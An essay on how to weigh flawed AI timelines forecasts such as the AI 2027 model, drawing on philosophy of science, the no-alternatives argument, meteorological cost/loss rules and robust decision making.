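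A forecaster who leaves out AI's contribution to AI research because nobody has measured it is in effect claiming that AI systems will go from completing 15-minute tasks to replacing a company's programmers without speeding up the company's research at all. Few people believe that, and it would be odd to build it into a forecast for the sake of rigour.

This is clearly right about a model assembled from parts, but less clearly right about a trend. METR's doubling time since 2019 already reflects everything that sped up or slowed down AI research in those years, including any help researchers had from AI tools. Extending that trend assumes that these influences will keep adding up to about the same total, without assuming that any one of them is zero. Adding a separate term for AI tools may then count part of their effect twice. Mowshowitz, who otherwise sided with the authors, said he would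 worry about this in any deeper version of the model.

The argument also covers factors that the modellers overlooked, such as the diminishing returns to research missing from the April model. A model that includes a factor that speeds up progress but omits one that slows it down can be less accurate than a model that omits both.

Even when modellers identify the right factor, a bad enough guess at its size makes the forecast less accurate than leaving the factor out. Suppose a factor will really bring the date forward by 10 months, and a forecaster's guesses at it are right on average but typically miss by 20 months in either direction. If the forecaster ignores the factor, the squared error is 10², or 100. If they include their guess, it averages 20², or 400. If they cut the guess to a fifth of its size, it averages 80. So Lifland and Kokotajlo are right that a factor without data belongs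 in the model, but a forecaster who knows very little about it should give it a much smaller effect than their intuition suggests.

### Doubt in both directions

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander named a common response to uncertain forecasts, in which a person reasons that because the situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict it, it will be fine. He was criticizing Cowen, who had argued that no one foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, that no one can foresee the results of AI either, and that existential risk from AI is therefore one distant possibility among many.

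Alexander considered three ways to turn this into a valid argument and found a problem with each. The first is that the chance is low because inventions have never wiped out humanity before. But we can also class AI as a more intelligent successor to an existing species, and by Alexander's count such successors have wiped out their predecessors every time. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so has a 1% chance. But anyone can make that number smaller by thinking of more outcomes, and there is no reason to consider them equally likely. The third is that we should treat a risk as zero until someone proves it is real. Alexander compared this to early 2020, when doctors announced that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, though nobody had yet studied whether it did.

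He is right that none of these works. He suggests assigning a probability of 50% in cases of total ignorance, but this runs into the same problem of counting outcomes. A person who knows nothing about when AGI will arrive can't give 50% to before 2030, 50% to the 2030s and 50% to later. Someone who spots the fallacy still needs a way to assign probabilities.

How doubt changes a forecast depends on where the forecast started. Suppose someone's median forecast for AGI is ten years away, with an 80% range of 5 to 20 years, on a lognormal curve like those in the AI 2027 code. They give AGI about a 1% chance of arriving within three years. If they decide they were overconfident and widen the range to 2.5 to 40 years without moving the median, that chance rises to 13%, and the chance that AGI takes more than thirty years rises from 2% to 15%. Becoming less sure therefore gives this person considerably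 more reason to worry about the near future.

Someone who believed the AI 2027 model and now doubts it should lower their probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 towards whatever they would have believed without the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo said that even a reader who rejected the superexponential curve entirely, but accepted their other choices, would get more than 10%. To conclude from there that it won't happen, a reader needs a positive reason to expect slow progress, not just a list of faults in the model.

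titotal didn't make this mistake. He thought that AI 2027's wide ranges still severely understated the uncertainty, and he recommended plans that hold up however AI turns out. But some readers of a critique like his will come away thinking that short timelines have been refuted. Alexander saw this happen with Cotra's Biological Anchors report. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) he writes that many of its critics showed that the model could be wrong and took this as permission to expect nothing unusual, when its main error turned out to be that its date was too late.

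### Theories and their rivals

Scientists also tend to keep a faulty theory until they have another. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite match Newton's theory, but they kept the theory until Einstein offered general relativity in 1915. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists normally reject a theory only when they accept a replacement. Every major theory faces results that it can't explain, so scientists who dropped a theory whenever this happened would never have one.

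The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists should consider a theory refuted only once they have a rival that explains everything the old theory got right and makes new predictions, some of which have been confirmed. titotal's critique offers no such rival, so by this rule it would not refute the AI 2027 model.

But Kuhn and Lakatos were writing about theories with a record of success. Newton's had made successful predictions for two centuries, and engineers could keep using it because they knew its errors were tiny. The AI 2027 model had no successful predictions when people started to rely on it, and nobody knows how large its errors are. Lakatos also wanted each new version of a theory to predict facts that researchers then discover, and he thought poorly of changes that only deal with known problems. Most of the 2025 revisions fixed faults that critics or the authors had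 found. And Kuhn and Lakatos were discussing which theory scientists should work on, which is much less risky than choosing a career based on it.

A more recent argument bears directly on whether a theory gains credibility when nobody can find an alternative. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, had string theory in mind, which physicists can't test with present technology but which many of them trust, partly because they have looked hard for a rival and found none. The paper proves that this failure can count as evidence. It concerns the chance that a theory is *empirically adequate*, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations, and it counts as rivals only theories that meet the same requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions. The proof needs these conditions:

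- Once we know how many rivals exist, the failure to find one tells us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
- The difficulty of the search, which includes the skill and resources of the searchers, is independent of the number of rivals.
- More rivals never make failure more likely, and a harder search never makes it less likely.
- More rivals never make it more likely that the theory is adequate.
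- At least two different numbers of rivals are possible for which both of these chances really do differ.

There may be infinitely many rivals, as long as we aren't certain of it. To see why the theorem holds, take a search of known difficulty. Let y_i be the probability that there are i rivals, t_i the chance that the theory is adequate if there are, and f_i the chance that the searchers find none of them. Then, summing over every pair of numbers i and k,

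P(adequate and none found) − P(adequate) × P(none found) = ½ Σ y_i y_k (t_i − t_k)(f_i − f_k)

Both t and f fall or stay the same as the number of rivals grows, so the two brackets never have opposite signs, and the total is positive. Failure to find a rival suggests that there are few, and if there are few, the theory we have is more likely to be right.

The theorem doesn't establish how much more likely the theory becomes, which depends almost entirely on the search. Suppose the theory is equally likely to have few rivals or many, and has a 50% chance of being adequate if there are few and a 10% chance if there are many. Before any search, its overall chance of being adequate is 30%. Suppose also that a thorough search would find no rivals 50% of the time if there are few and 5% of the time if there are many. If that search finds none, the theory's chance rises to 46%. But if the searchers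 barely looked, or the problem was far beyond them, they might find none 95% of the time if there are few and 90% of the time if there are many. Their failure would then raise the theory's chance to only 30.5%.

Often we don't know which sort of search it was. If we start by treating the two sorts as equally likely, the failure raises the probability that the theory is right from 30% to 34%, and the probability that the search was nearly hopeless from 50% to 77%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the same failure may be better evidence that the problem is too hard for current science than that the theory is right.

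*A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a version of the result that doesn't need difficulty to be independent of the number of rivals, so rejecting that condition doesn't defeat the argument. *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* objects that the support a theory gains this way may be too slight to matter. In *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, van Basshuysen (2015) objects that the proof can persuade only people who already accept that theories can gain support without direct evidence. titotal, who wants models to have either strong conceptual reasons or a good match with data, may well not accept that.

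The AI 2027 model does badly on this test even if we accept the theorem. titotal had already drawn several rival curves through METR's data. A defender could exclude most of these by requiring that a rival include every important factor, but then it matters how hard anyone has looked for one. Lifland estimated that the timelines model got about 5% as much effort as the AI 2027 scenario. The model's critics had mostly spent their time finding faults, and titotal expected that any forecast of his own would be shaky too. The natural explanation for the lack of a better model is that few people have tried to build one and the problem is very hard.

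Dawid and colleagues use the Higgs mechanism as an example of the argument working. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that nothing else could account for their data, because a large field had searched for decades. Even so, they were confident only in the general mechanism, not in any particular version of it. If anything in AI forecasting has comparable support, it would be a broad claim, such as that capabilities tend to follow measurable trends. The AI 2027 model's assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last is far too specific to have that support.

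### How much weight

A person who accepts all four arguments should give the model some weight, but the arguments don't establish how much. Suppose that, without the model, they would give a superhuman coder a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and that the corrected model gives 30%. Their estimate would be 7.5% if they gave the model a tenth of the weight, and 27.5% if they gave it nine-tenths. They could defend either estimate by saying that the model is the least bad one available.

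The model's defenders don't agree on how much weight to give it either. Lifland said it influenced his overall view of timelines more than any other model. Mowshowitz said AI 2027 had moved him modestly towards earlier dates, but his median was still substantially later than 2027. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander recommends seeking out forecasts of this kind but treating them only as small updates.

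## The case for rejecting a model without replacing it

Lifland and Kokotajlo defended their timelines model as the least bad one available. Thane Ruthenis, a user of the forum LessWrong, replied that an analysis can be more or less rigorous but "isn't graded on a curve". If every model in a field is poor, the best one is still poor, and someone who knows only that it ranks first doesn't know how far off its dates may be.

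Doctors bled pneumonia patients for centuries because they had nothing better. In 1835 the French physician Pierre Louis reported on 77 such patients. Of those bled in the first four days of illness, 44% died, compared with 25% of those bled later. The comparison was crude, since anyone bled later had already survived the first few days. But his figures were a reason to doubt the treatment, and doctors could stop bleeding patients even though nobody would have an effective treatment for decades.

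Both sides accept that a model has to meet some minimum standard, but disagree about how high it should be. Mowshowitz thought titotal was holding AI forecasting to the standards of physics by demanding strong conceptual support or a good match with existing data. Lifland agreed that absolute quality matters, but thought relative quality matters a lot when deciding whether to publish.

Some of the evidence in *Response to titotal's critique* supports the critics. Lifland and Kokotajlo argue there, as reassurance, that large corrections are normal in this field. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which inspired many of their modelling choices, seems to have had errors in key parameters, and fixing them would move its median from about 2040 to about 2030. Kokotajlo also describes a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI that put the compute needed to run transformative AI eight to ten orders of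 magnitude above GPT-4's, which Kokotajlo thought was far too high. If serious models often contain errors that shift their forecasts by a decade, even the best of them could easily be wrong by that much.

### A model made to fit its authors' views

Thane's main complaint was that the AI 2027 model had many adjustable numbers and that its authors had set them to whatever felt right. He thought choosing both the curve and its parameters by feel was no better than drawing the graph by hand. If the complaint is correct, a reader learns that some thoughtful people with good forecasting records expect AGI soon, and that they chose a formula that fits that expectation. Thane gave their expectation some weight, but considered it a completely different kind of evidence from a trend extended without adjustment.

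A made-up example shows how much this sort of tuning can weaken a model's evidence. Suppose we think AGI is equally likely to come early or late, and an untuned model gives the right answer 70% of the time. If it predicts early AGI, we should be 70% confident that AGI will come early. Now suppose the modeller already expects early AGI and, nine times out of ten when the model predicts late AGI, adjusts it until it predicts early AGI. The model would then predict early AGI 97% of the time if AGI is coming early and 93% of the time if it isn't, so that prediction should raise our confidence only from 50% to 51%.

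If the same modeller publishes a late result, however, we should be 70% confident in it, because the tuning never produces late results. So it matters whether the AI 2027 model's results ever differed from what its authors expected. They did, and the model helped to move Kokotajlo's median to 2028. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* quotes him as writing that the gaps method probably convinced him because events, such as a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, had already shaped his intuitions. Lifland moved his own median to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. In January 2026 he still expected an automated coder about a year and a half later than the new model's forecast, a gap that would not exist if he had tuned the model until it felt right.

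Lifland partly accepted the criticism. He had tried not to fit the parameters to his existing beliefs but thought he probably had to some extent, and he agreed that the large number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. In an interview, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), he described the timelines and takeoff forecasts as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

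Another LessWrong commenter defended the timelines forecast as a sanity check, meant to show that the scenario didn't break sharply with existing trends. Thane doubted that the check was hard to pass, because a modeller who can choose any curves and parameters can find a "trend" that leads to almost any scenario.

The argument therefore partly succeeds. The model adds less evidence than its equations and code suggest, and someone who already knew what Lifland and Kokotajlo believed should change their view only slightly after seeing it. But it is still some evidence, because it changed its authors' minds.

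### When a formal model misleads

People trust a date more when it comes at the end of a simulation with appendices than when someone says "I have a feeling it will be 2028", and titotal thought this was how people came to treat AI 2027 as rigorous research. Kokotajlo had announced it as "deeply researched", and Scott Alexander and others sometimes cited the length of the supplementary research as a reason to take the scenario seriously. Lifland thought this mostly fair but accepted that people could read too much into it. AI 2027's front page was more careful and described predicting superhuman AI as an impossible task.

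A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a bad formal model can be worse than none. One of the commenter's two examples from economics was Paul Samuelson's forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. In the 1961 edition of his bestselling textbook, Samuelson put Soviet output at about half of American output but growing faster, and estimated that it might catch up as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. By the 1980 edition, the dates had moved to 2002 and 2012. The economists David Levy and Sandra Peart traced these changes in *Soviet Growth and American Textbooks* (2011).

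The commenter called the forecast one of inevitable overtaking, which is a little unfair, because Samuelson gave a range that depended on growth rates. But the calculation behind it was very weak, because it depended entirely on the Soviet economy growing faster than the American one for decades. An economy half the size of another catches up in 23 years if it grows about 3 percentage points faster each year, and in 36 years if it grows about 2 points faster. Someone who had assumed that Soviet output would stay at half the American level would have done much better.

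The other example was *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), in which Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average. Politicians who wanted spending cuts, including Paul Ryan in the United States and Olli Rehn at the European Commission, used the 90% figure. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin recalculated the average and got growth of 2.2% a year.

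The commenter blamed a spreadsheet error. The error was real and left five of the twenty countries out of the average, but it accounted for only about 0.3 of the 2.3-point difference. Most of the rest came from leaving out some years of data and from a weighting that counted one terrible year in New Zealand as much as nineteen years in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error and defended their weighting.

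Herndon and his co-authors showed that the average was wrong without offering a new theory of debt and growth, so the example clearly supports the critics on that point. It's less clear that either piece of work was worse than nothing. Politicians who wanted to cut spending in 2010 had other reasons, and might have cut just as much without the paper. Herndon, then a graduate student, could also find the mistakes because Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet, and he couldn't have checked a politician's instinct about debt that way.

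The examples do show how a formal model can cause harm that a hunch usually doesn't. People repeat its numbers without the conditions, and few look at the calculation. A reader who would give a stranger's hunch about 2027 almost no weight may give it a lot of weight once it comes with a simulation. That reader is worse off with the model unless it is more reliable than it appears.

### "We do not know"

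titotal declined to offer a forecast partly because he thought that turning his beliefs into yearly predictions would encourage overconfidence and leave people blindsided when reality turned out stranger than expected. A reader of the critique put it more simply: we can say we don't know, and that is okay.

Rejecting a model without replacing it is respectable in other sciences. In 1985 American seismologists predicted that a magnitude 6 earthquake would strike Parkfield, California, around 1988, and almost certainly before 1993. It came in 2004. The US Geological Survey now says that nobody has ever predicted a major earthquake, and it doesn't need to offer a date of its own to justify rejecting other people's predictions.

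Seismologists who decline to predict a date still know roughly how often large earthquakes strike a given region, and builders can use that. There is no such rate for AGI. Thane thought AGI still required theoretical insights that nobody has had, in which case we can do no better than assume a constant chance of arrival each year. But the median wait then depends on the chance we assume. It is about 14 years if the chance is 5% a year, and 34 if it is 2%. Lifland raised a similar problem. Extreme uncertainty could mean that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, which gives a 1% chance in the next ten, or it could mean giving some weight to what people at AI companies expect, which gives a far higher chance.

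"We don't know" can be a valid conclusion about a model, but it needs an argument, and it doesn't tell us what to believe instead. titotal's six curves provide that argument by showing that, in 2025, METR's data could not settle when AGI would arrive. They equally weaken any confident claim, based on the same data, that AGI was far away.

titotal wasn't entirely agnostic either. He was confident that a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself explosively through better software without needing more hardware, would not work. If he is right, much of the AI 2027 scenario fails, whatever happens with the timelines code. But he only asserted this in his conclusion. *The practical value of flawed models* makes a related complaint, that he was appropriately uncertain about the technical timelines but much more confident in his philosophical conclusions. Readers who accept his criticisms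 of the code shouldn't feel that they have to accept his wider views about AI as well.

### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the general version of Thane's point in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Scientists often infer that a theory is true because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. But they can compare only the theories that someone has thought of, and if the true one is not among them, the best of them is still false.

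A forecaster can be confident that one timelines model is the best available and still doubt that it is roughly right. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that at least one existing model is roughly right, and an 80% chance that, if so, it is the one ranked first. They should then give the top model a 16% chance of being roughly right. Further comparison between existing models can raise the 80%, but it doesn't make it more likely that any of them is roughly right.

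Kyle Stanford added historical evidence in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence as well as the ones they held, and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, thought particles from all over a parent's body carried its traits to its offspring. By Stanford's account, he never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. If scientists as good as Darwin kept missing serious alternatives, we should expect to be missing some too.

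For example, a forecaster who picked the best AI timelines model at the start of 2025 could not have picked one based on METR's time-horizon trend, because METR did not publish that work until March. Lifland and Jurkovic had a version of the gaps method before METR published. Once they had the trend, starting from the RE-Bench score made less sense, and Lifland later agreed that they should perhaps have dropped it.

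Peter Lipton made two replies to van Fraassen in *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993). The first is that scientists can always make their list of theories complete by adding the option that a theory is false. The second is that ranking theories reliably takes background knowledge that is mostly true, so people who are good at ranking must have some ability to find the truth. The first reply is correct but doesn't help much here, because "none of these curves" gives no date. The second is more persuasive for a mature science than for AI forecasting, where people disagree about the background knowledge too.

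A better reply is that a forecast can be accurate even if the theory behind it is false. Ptolemy's astronomers put the Earth at the centre of the universe and still predicted the positions of the planets fairly well. A timelines model could likewise have the wrong mechanism and give roughly the right decade. But those astronomers could check their predictions against the sky, whereas nobody can yet check a predicted date for AGI. So, unlike them, we can't dismiss the worry that our best model is only the best of a bad lot.

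### Probabilities as a basis for policy

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for rejecting a whole class of forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a risk. An insurer can count past car crashes, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction, and no events similar enough to use instead. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from known laws, but no comparable theory covers AI. That leaves personal judgment, and they think putting a number on it makes it look more precise than it is.

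Critics point to how widely the forecasts differ. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The highest quarter of expert estimates were at least 100 times the lowest quarter of superforecaster estimates.

They also argue that we can't measure anyone's skill at predicting rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and none of them happens. The first forecaster's estimates implied a 37% chance of that outcome, and the second's implied 90%. The evidence therefore favours the second by only about 2.5 to 1, which is weak evidence for choosing between forecasts that differ by a factor of ten.

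Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about government rather than evidence. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle applies to a law that bans open AI models because of someone's 10% estimate, but not to a person choosing a career, who is free to act on a hunch. A reader could therefore accept the whole essay and still let AI 2027 influence their own plans.

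The argument is also weaker against timelines than against extinction estimates. METR's series of time horizons is short, but it consists of measurements, and forecasters can check their predictions against next year's. Carlsmith's chain of premises has little data of this kind, so the argument is much stronger against it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their objection to risk probabilities, but by then they had a competing view. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They attach no probabilities to this prediction, but people can still test it. Their 2024 objections didn't depend on it, so if it turns out to be wrong, the estimates they criticised will be no better supported.

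### Which faults need a rival

One way to sort the faults in a model is to ask whether each would matter if no other model existed. A coding error would, because the output doesn't follow from the modellers' own assumptions. Guessed inputs alone are a weaker reason to reject a model, because any replacement will also contain guesses.

| Fault | Example from AI 2027 | Does it count without a rival? |
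|---|---|---|
| Coding error | The research speed-up rose too fast | Yes |
| Write-up doesn't match the code | The RE-Bench curve never fed the simulation | Yes |
| Failed backtest | AI progress ran at 0.6 times its unaided pace in 2022 | Yes, if the model should cover the past |
| Output barely depends on the data | A 15-nanosecond starting horizon left the most likely date in 2026 | Yes, if the test is fair |
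| Guessed parameter | Months needed to work without feedback | Mostly no |
| Omitted factor | Regulation, or the supply of training data | Mostly no |

A fault that counts against a model even when there is no rival model isn't necessarily fatal. The forecasters could fix the coding error and keep the rest of the model. They could resolve the RE-Bench mismatch by explaining it, since no date changed. Another fault of this kind was a contradiction inside the gaps method. To estimate how long AI would take to handle large codebases, the forecasters assumed that time horizons would be doubling every three months. But titotal pointed out that in the superexponential runs, time horizons would by then be doubling in little more than one month.

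The backtest is harder to judge. titotal argued that 2025 isn't a special year, so a sound model should give sensible answers when run backwards from it. AI Futures Project replied that if progress sped up in 2024, a model that correctly uses the new pace will fit the older data badly. This is a fair defence of a poor fit to old time horizons, but it doesn't excuse the 0.6, which nobody believed and which came from the bug.

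Mowshowitz offered a similar defence against the nanosecond test, which was that the model was built to start from 15 minutes, not 15 nanoseconds. But he also thought that playing with a model until it gives a stupid answer, then finding out why, is a great way to fix it. Here, the stupid answer showed that the assumed shape of the curve produced much of the result that readers might have credited to METR's measurements, which matters even to someone who only wants to start from 15 minutes.

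Critics who complain about guesses have to say what they would do instead. Even METR's plain exponential, which titotal preferred, gives no date for a superhuman coder until someone guesses how long a time horizon such a coder needs. Jurkovic's and Lifland's guesses give dates four years apart. The newest version of the authors' model still needs guesses too. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, each author chose how much weight to give three methods. The complaint about omitted factors has a similar problem. titotal listed regulation, investment, the supply of data and the distribution of talent among those missing from the April model, but any model small enough to understand will leave out most of these.

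A guess or an omission can sometimes count against a model even when critics offer no alternative. Anyone using the superexponential curve would have had to guess how quickly the doublings shorten, but the April model treated its guess as certain when it didn't have to. The model also didn't properly allow for diminishing returns to research. Once someone had noticed this, the authors knew in which direction the omission shifted the forecast date and could correct it.

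This sorting changes how much of titotal's case still holds. The faults that counted on their own were reason enough to reject the model as published in April 2025, even without a better one. But its authors then fixed most of those faults, and a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 remained a serious possibility in the corrected version. Critics of that version have to rely much more on objections to its guesses and its choice of curve. They can still say that these leave the date very uncertain. But if they say the model is too bad to use at all, it's reasonable to ask what they are comparing it with.

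### Review before publication

If some faults count against a forecast even when critics have no better one, someone could look for those faults before the forecast reaches the public. Traditional peer review is one way to do this, and Tyler Cowen asked for both peer review and formal modelling in *Modeling errors in AI doom circles*, on Marginal Revolution.

Cowen's demands for formal modelling and for review are separate, and AI 2027 had already met the first. Part of titotal's worry was that the model's formality made people trust it too much. So the episode supports Cowen on review much more than on modelling.

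Mowshowitz counted the public criticism as peer review. He thought it absurd to suggest that the AI 2027 team should have gone to a journal, and considered the traditional system completely broken. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight made a similar argument in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse* (2025), describing journal review as years of delay in which authors hide their flaws and distracted reviewers skim the result. dynomight guessed that published papers contain ten to a hundred times as many mistakes as people generally think, and thought the exchange between titotal and the AI 2027 team looked like the system we should want, in which people post ideas quickly, criticise them openly and admit their errors.

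A reader replied to Mowshowitz that he had missed the point of journal review, which is that it happens before publication. An editor chooses independent reviewers, and the authors have to satisfy them. Most people who read AI 2027 lacked the time or expertise to check its methods and would never see titotal's critique, but they could see pages of serious-looking appendices. The reader added that journal review wouldn't have stopped titotal from writing his critique afterwards.

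One of dynomight's readers pointed out that machine learning already relies largely on open posting and public criticism, and thought it worked worse than the rest of computer science. Public critics concentrate on a few famous papers, whereas peer review requires some expert to read the obscure ones too. titotal's critique fits this pattern, since he checked AI 2027's code because the forecast was popular. Mowshowitz also saw this but thought the system should work that way, with people who want reviewers attracting them by getting views.

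I think the reader's reply to Mowshowitz is right about timing, but a journal would have been a poor solution.

 dynomight's reader put journal review at about two years, and the authors replaced this model after eight months. Referees don't always check calculations either. Reinhart and Rogoff's paper appeared in a conference issue that skipped the journal's usual refereeing, but an ordinary referee might never have opened the spreadsheet.

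AI 2027 mainly needed one or two independent people to run the code and compare its output with METR's past data before the launch. Its bounty paid for some checking of this sort, but only after almost a million people had visited the website.

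## The case for judging a model by the decision it serves

A reviewer checking the AI 2027 code before its launch would have had to decide what standard it needed to meet. A bug that moves the median by nine months matters to someone choosing whether to start a five-year degree, but not to someone deciding whether to spend a weekend reading about AI policy. People who hold the third position conclude that we can only judge whether a model is adequate for a stated use, and that nobody should accept or reject one in general.

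### Adequate for what?

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker has worked out this idea in detail. She treats a model as a tool, whereas a more familiar view treats it as a picture that should be accurate and, ideally, complete. For Parker, a model is adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. One of her examples is a computer model of storm surges, the local rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. Even if it gets many other things wrong, the model is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it with their usual methods, will almost always predict correctly whether the water will pass a dangerous level in the next 48 hours.

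This definition covers the user and the circumstances as well as the model. People may learn nothing from very accurate equations if they can't follow them. Researchers comparing water policies for the Rhine delta needed a model accurate enough to rank the policies and fast enough to explore many of them within a five-year programme.

Climate scientists already judge models by their use. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they used CMIP6, an international collection of climate models. They gave less weight to some of the models, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

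Critics can use this test without a rival model. A climate model that leaves out the ocean's internal movements can't show how those movements will change, so we can reject it for that purpose even if nobody has a better one. It might still give a useful rough estimate of global temperature.

But it can be hard to check whether a model is adequate. Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, says one obstacle is having limited observations of what is being modeled, and nobody has observed AGI at all. When we can't tell whether a model is adequate for the purpose we care about, she suggests looking for a related purpose that is easier to achieve. For example, a climate model may be too poor to predict warming within a stated margin but good enough to show that a certain amount of warming is possible.

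The AI 2027 model can be judged the same way. Nobody could show that it was adequate for predicting the date of a superhuman coder. It may have been adequate for showing that a superhuman coder was possible by the end of 2027, but titotal's six curves showed this about as well and were much simpler. For most decisions, people also need to know whether something is likely enough to act on.

*A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis 2026) uses a case from microbiome research to argue that the test can fail when the people who use the data aren't the people who produced them. The argument is about models of data, not forecasts, but AI 2027's forecasters were similarly separate from the readers who planned around it. The forecasters couldn't check their model against purposes they didn't know about, and the readers who had those purposes mostly couldn't check the model.

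### When a wrong probability is good enough

Meteorologists use a simple rule to connect forecasts with decisions. Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Someone who protects pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't protect loses pL on average. So protection is worth buying when

p > C/L

Suppose C is 1, and three models give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 40% for the loss. The table shows the average gain from protecting, pL − C.

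| Probability of the loss | Gain if L = 20 | Gain if L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | −0.6 |
| 25% | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 7 | 0.6 |

If the loss is 20, the threshold is 5%. All three probabilities are above it, so we should protect no matter which model is right, and settling the modellers' disagreement wouldn't change the decision. If the loss is 4, the threshold is 25%, and the decision depends on which model is right. We should protect if the highest probability is right, but not if the lowest is.

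The same rule shows how a model can do harm. Suppose protecting against a loss of 4 costs 1, and the true probability of the loss is 10%, but the only available model gives 60%. Someone who trusts the model pays 1 to save 0.4 on average. If they would otherwise have done nothing, the model leaves them worse off, even though no better model was available. But if the loss is 20, the same error does no harm, because protecting costs 1 and saves 2 on average at the true probability.

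Real thresholds vary a lot. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists estimates of C/L, including 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard growers and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A grower with a threshold of 3% needs a forecast that distinguishes 1% from 10%, but loses nothing if it confuses 30% with 60%.

The rule is harder to apply to AI because protection rarely prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction e, the threshold rises to C/(eL). With a cost of 1 and a loss of 20, the threshold rises from 5% to 25% if protection prevents only a fifth of the loss, and the disagreement between the three models matters again. Nobody knows how much a particular career or law would reduce the risk from AI, so someone can be sure that a catastrophe would be enormous and still not know whether their threshold is 1% or 50%.

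Disagreement between models can matter a great deal when people have to choose between several ways of spending the same money, as they usually do. This is true even if the loss is human extinction and C/L is so small that almost any probability justifies acting rather than doing nothing. Suppose a foundation can spend 1 on preventing a pandemic or 1 on preventing an AI catastrophe, and either would avert a loss of 20. If the pandemic has a probability of 15%, preventing it saves 3 on average. Preventing the AI catastrophe saves 2, 5 or 8 on average, depending on which of the three models is right. The AI spending is worth more than it costs under every model, but the foundation should prefer the pandemic work if the lowest probability is correct.

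The rule also minimises the average loss, which makes sense for a council that grits its roads every winter. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a disaster should act at lower probabilities. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives an example covering 30 days, each with a one-in-30 chance of a hazard, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. The forecaster should accept false alarms on 8% of the safe days to minimise the average loss, but on 23% to limit the rare, very large losses. Taleb's argument for precaution against COVID-19 also gave priority to avoiding extreme losses.

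### One forecast, many users

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, where Richardson worked, measured how much its forecasts were worth to different users. One set predicted, five days ahead, whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. For users with a C/L of about 0.3, a yes-or-no forecast was worth up to 40% as much as a perfect one. For users with a C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6, it was worth nothing, because they did at least as well by always protecting or never protecting. When the centre gave probabilities and let users choose their own thresholds, all users gained more than from the yes-or-no forecast, and many more benefited.

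The same forecasts of heavy rain scored 0.06 on one standard measure of skill and about 0.65 on another, where 1 is perfect on both. The first is an average over users with every possible threshold, most of whom got nothing from forecasts of such a rare event. The second is close to the value for the users who benefited most. Either yes or no would therefore have been a fair answer to whether the forecasts were good in general.

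A headline date such as 2027 works much like a yes-or-no forecast. It suits readers whose plans depend on that year. The full set of probabilities in the timelines write-up was more useful because readers could compare them with their own thresholds.

If it rains on only 40% of the days to which weather forecasters gave a 60% chance, they can relabel their 60% as 40%. But nobody can correct an AGI forecast this way, so a reader who compares a model's 30% with a threshold of 25% is relying on precision the model doesn't have. Comparing that 30% with a threshold of 2% is much safer.

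### Testing plans against many futures

During the Falklands War in 1982, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, were arguing about combat simulations. Sceptics challenged the simulations' defenders to predict the war while the British fleet was still at sea. The defenders declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what insight anyone could get from models whose predictions they couldn't trust.

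Robert Lempert, who later developed a method called Robust Decision Making with colleagues at RAND, thinks the sceptics should instead have asked whether the simulations could help the British decide which forces to send and how to use them.

The method is meant for deep uncertainty, in which people can't agree on the right model or the probabilities to put into it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes running models hundreds or thousands of times to see how plans perform across a range of plausible futures. Analysts start with the goals, the available plans and the uncertain factors, then look for the conditions in which each plan fails. They try to repair the plan, often by adding signposts, events that would prompt a change of course. They prefer a plan that does reasonably well in most futures to one that is ideal in the most likely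 future but terrible in others.

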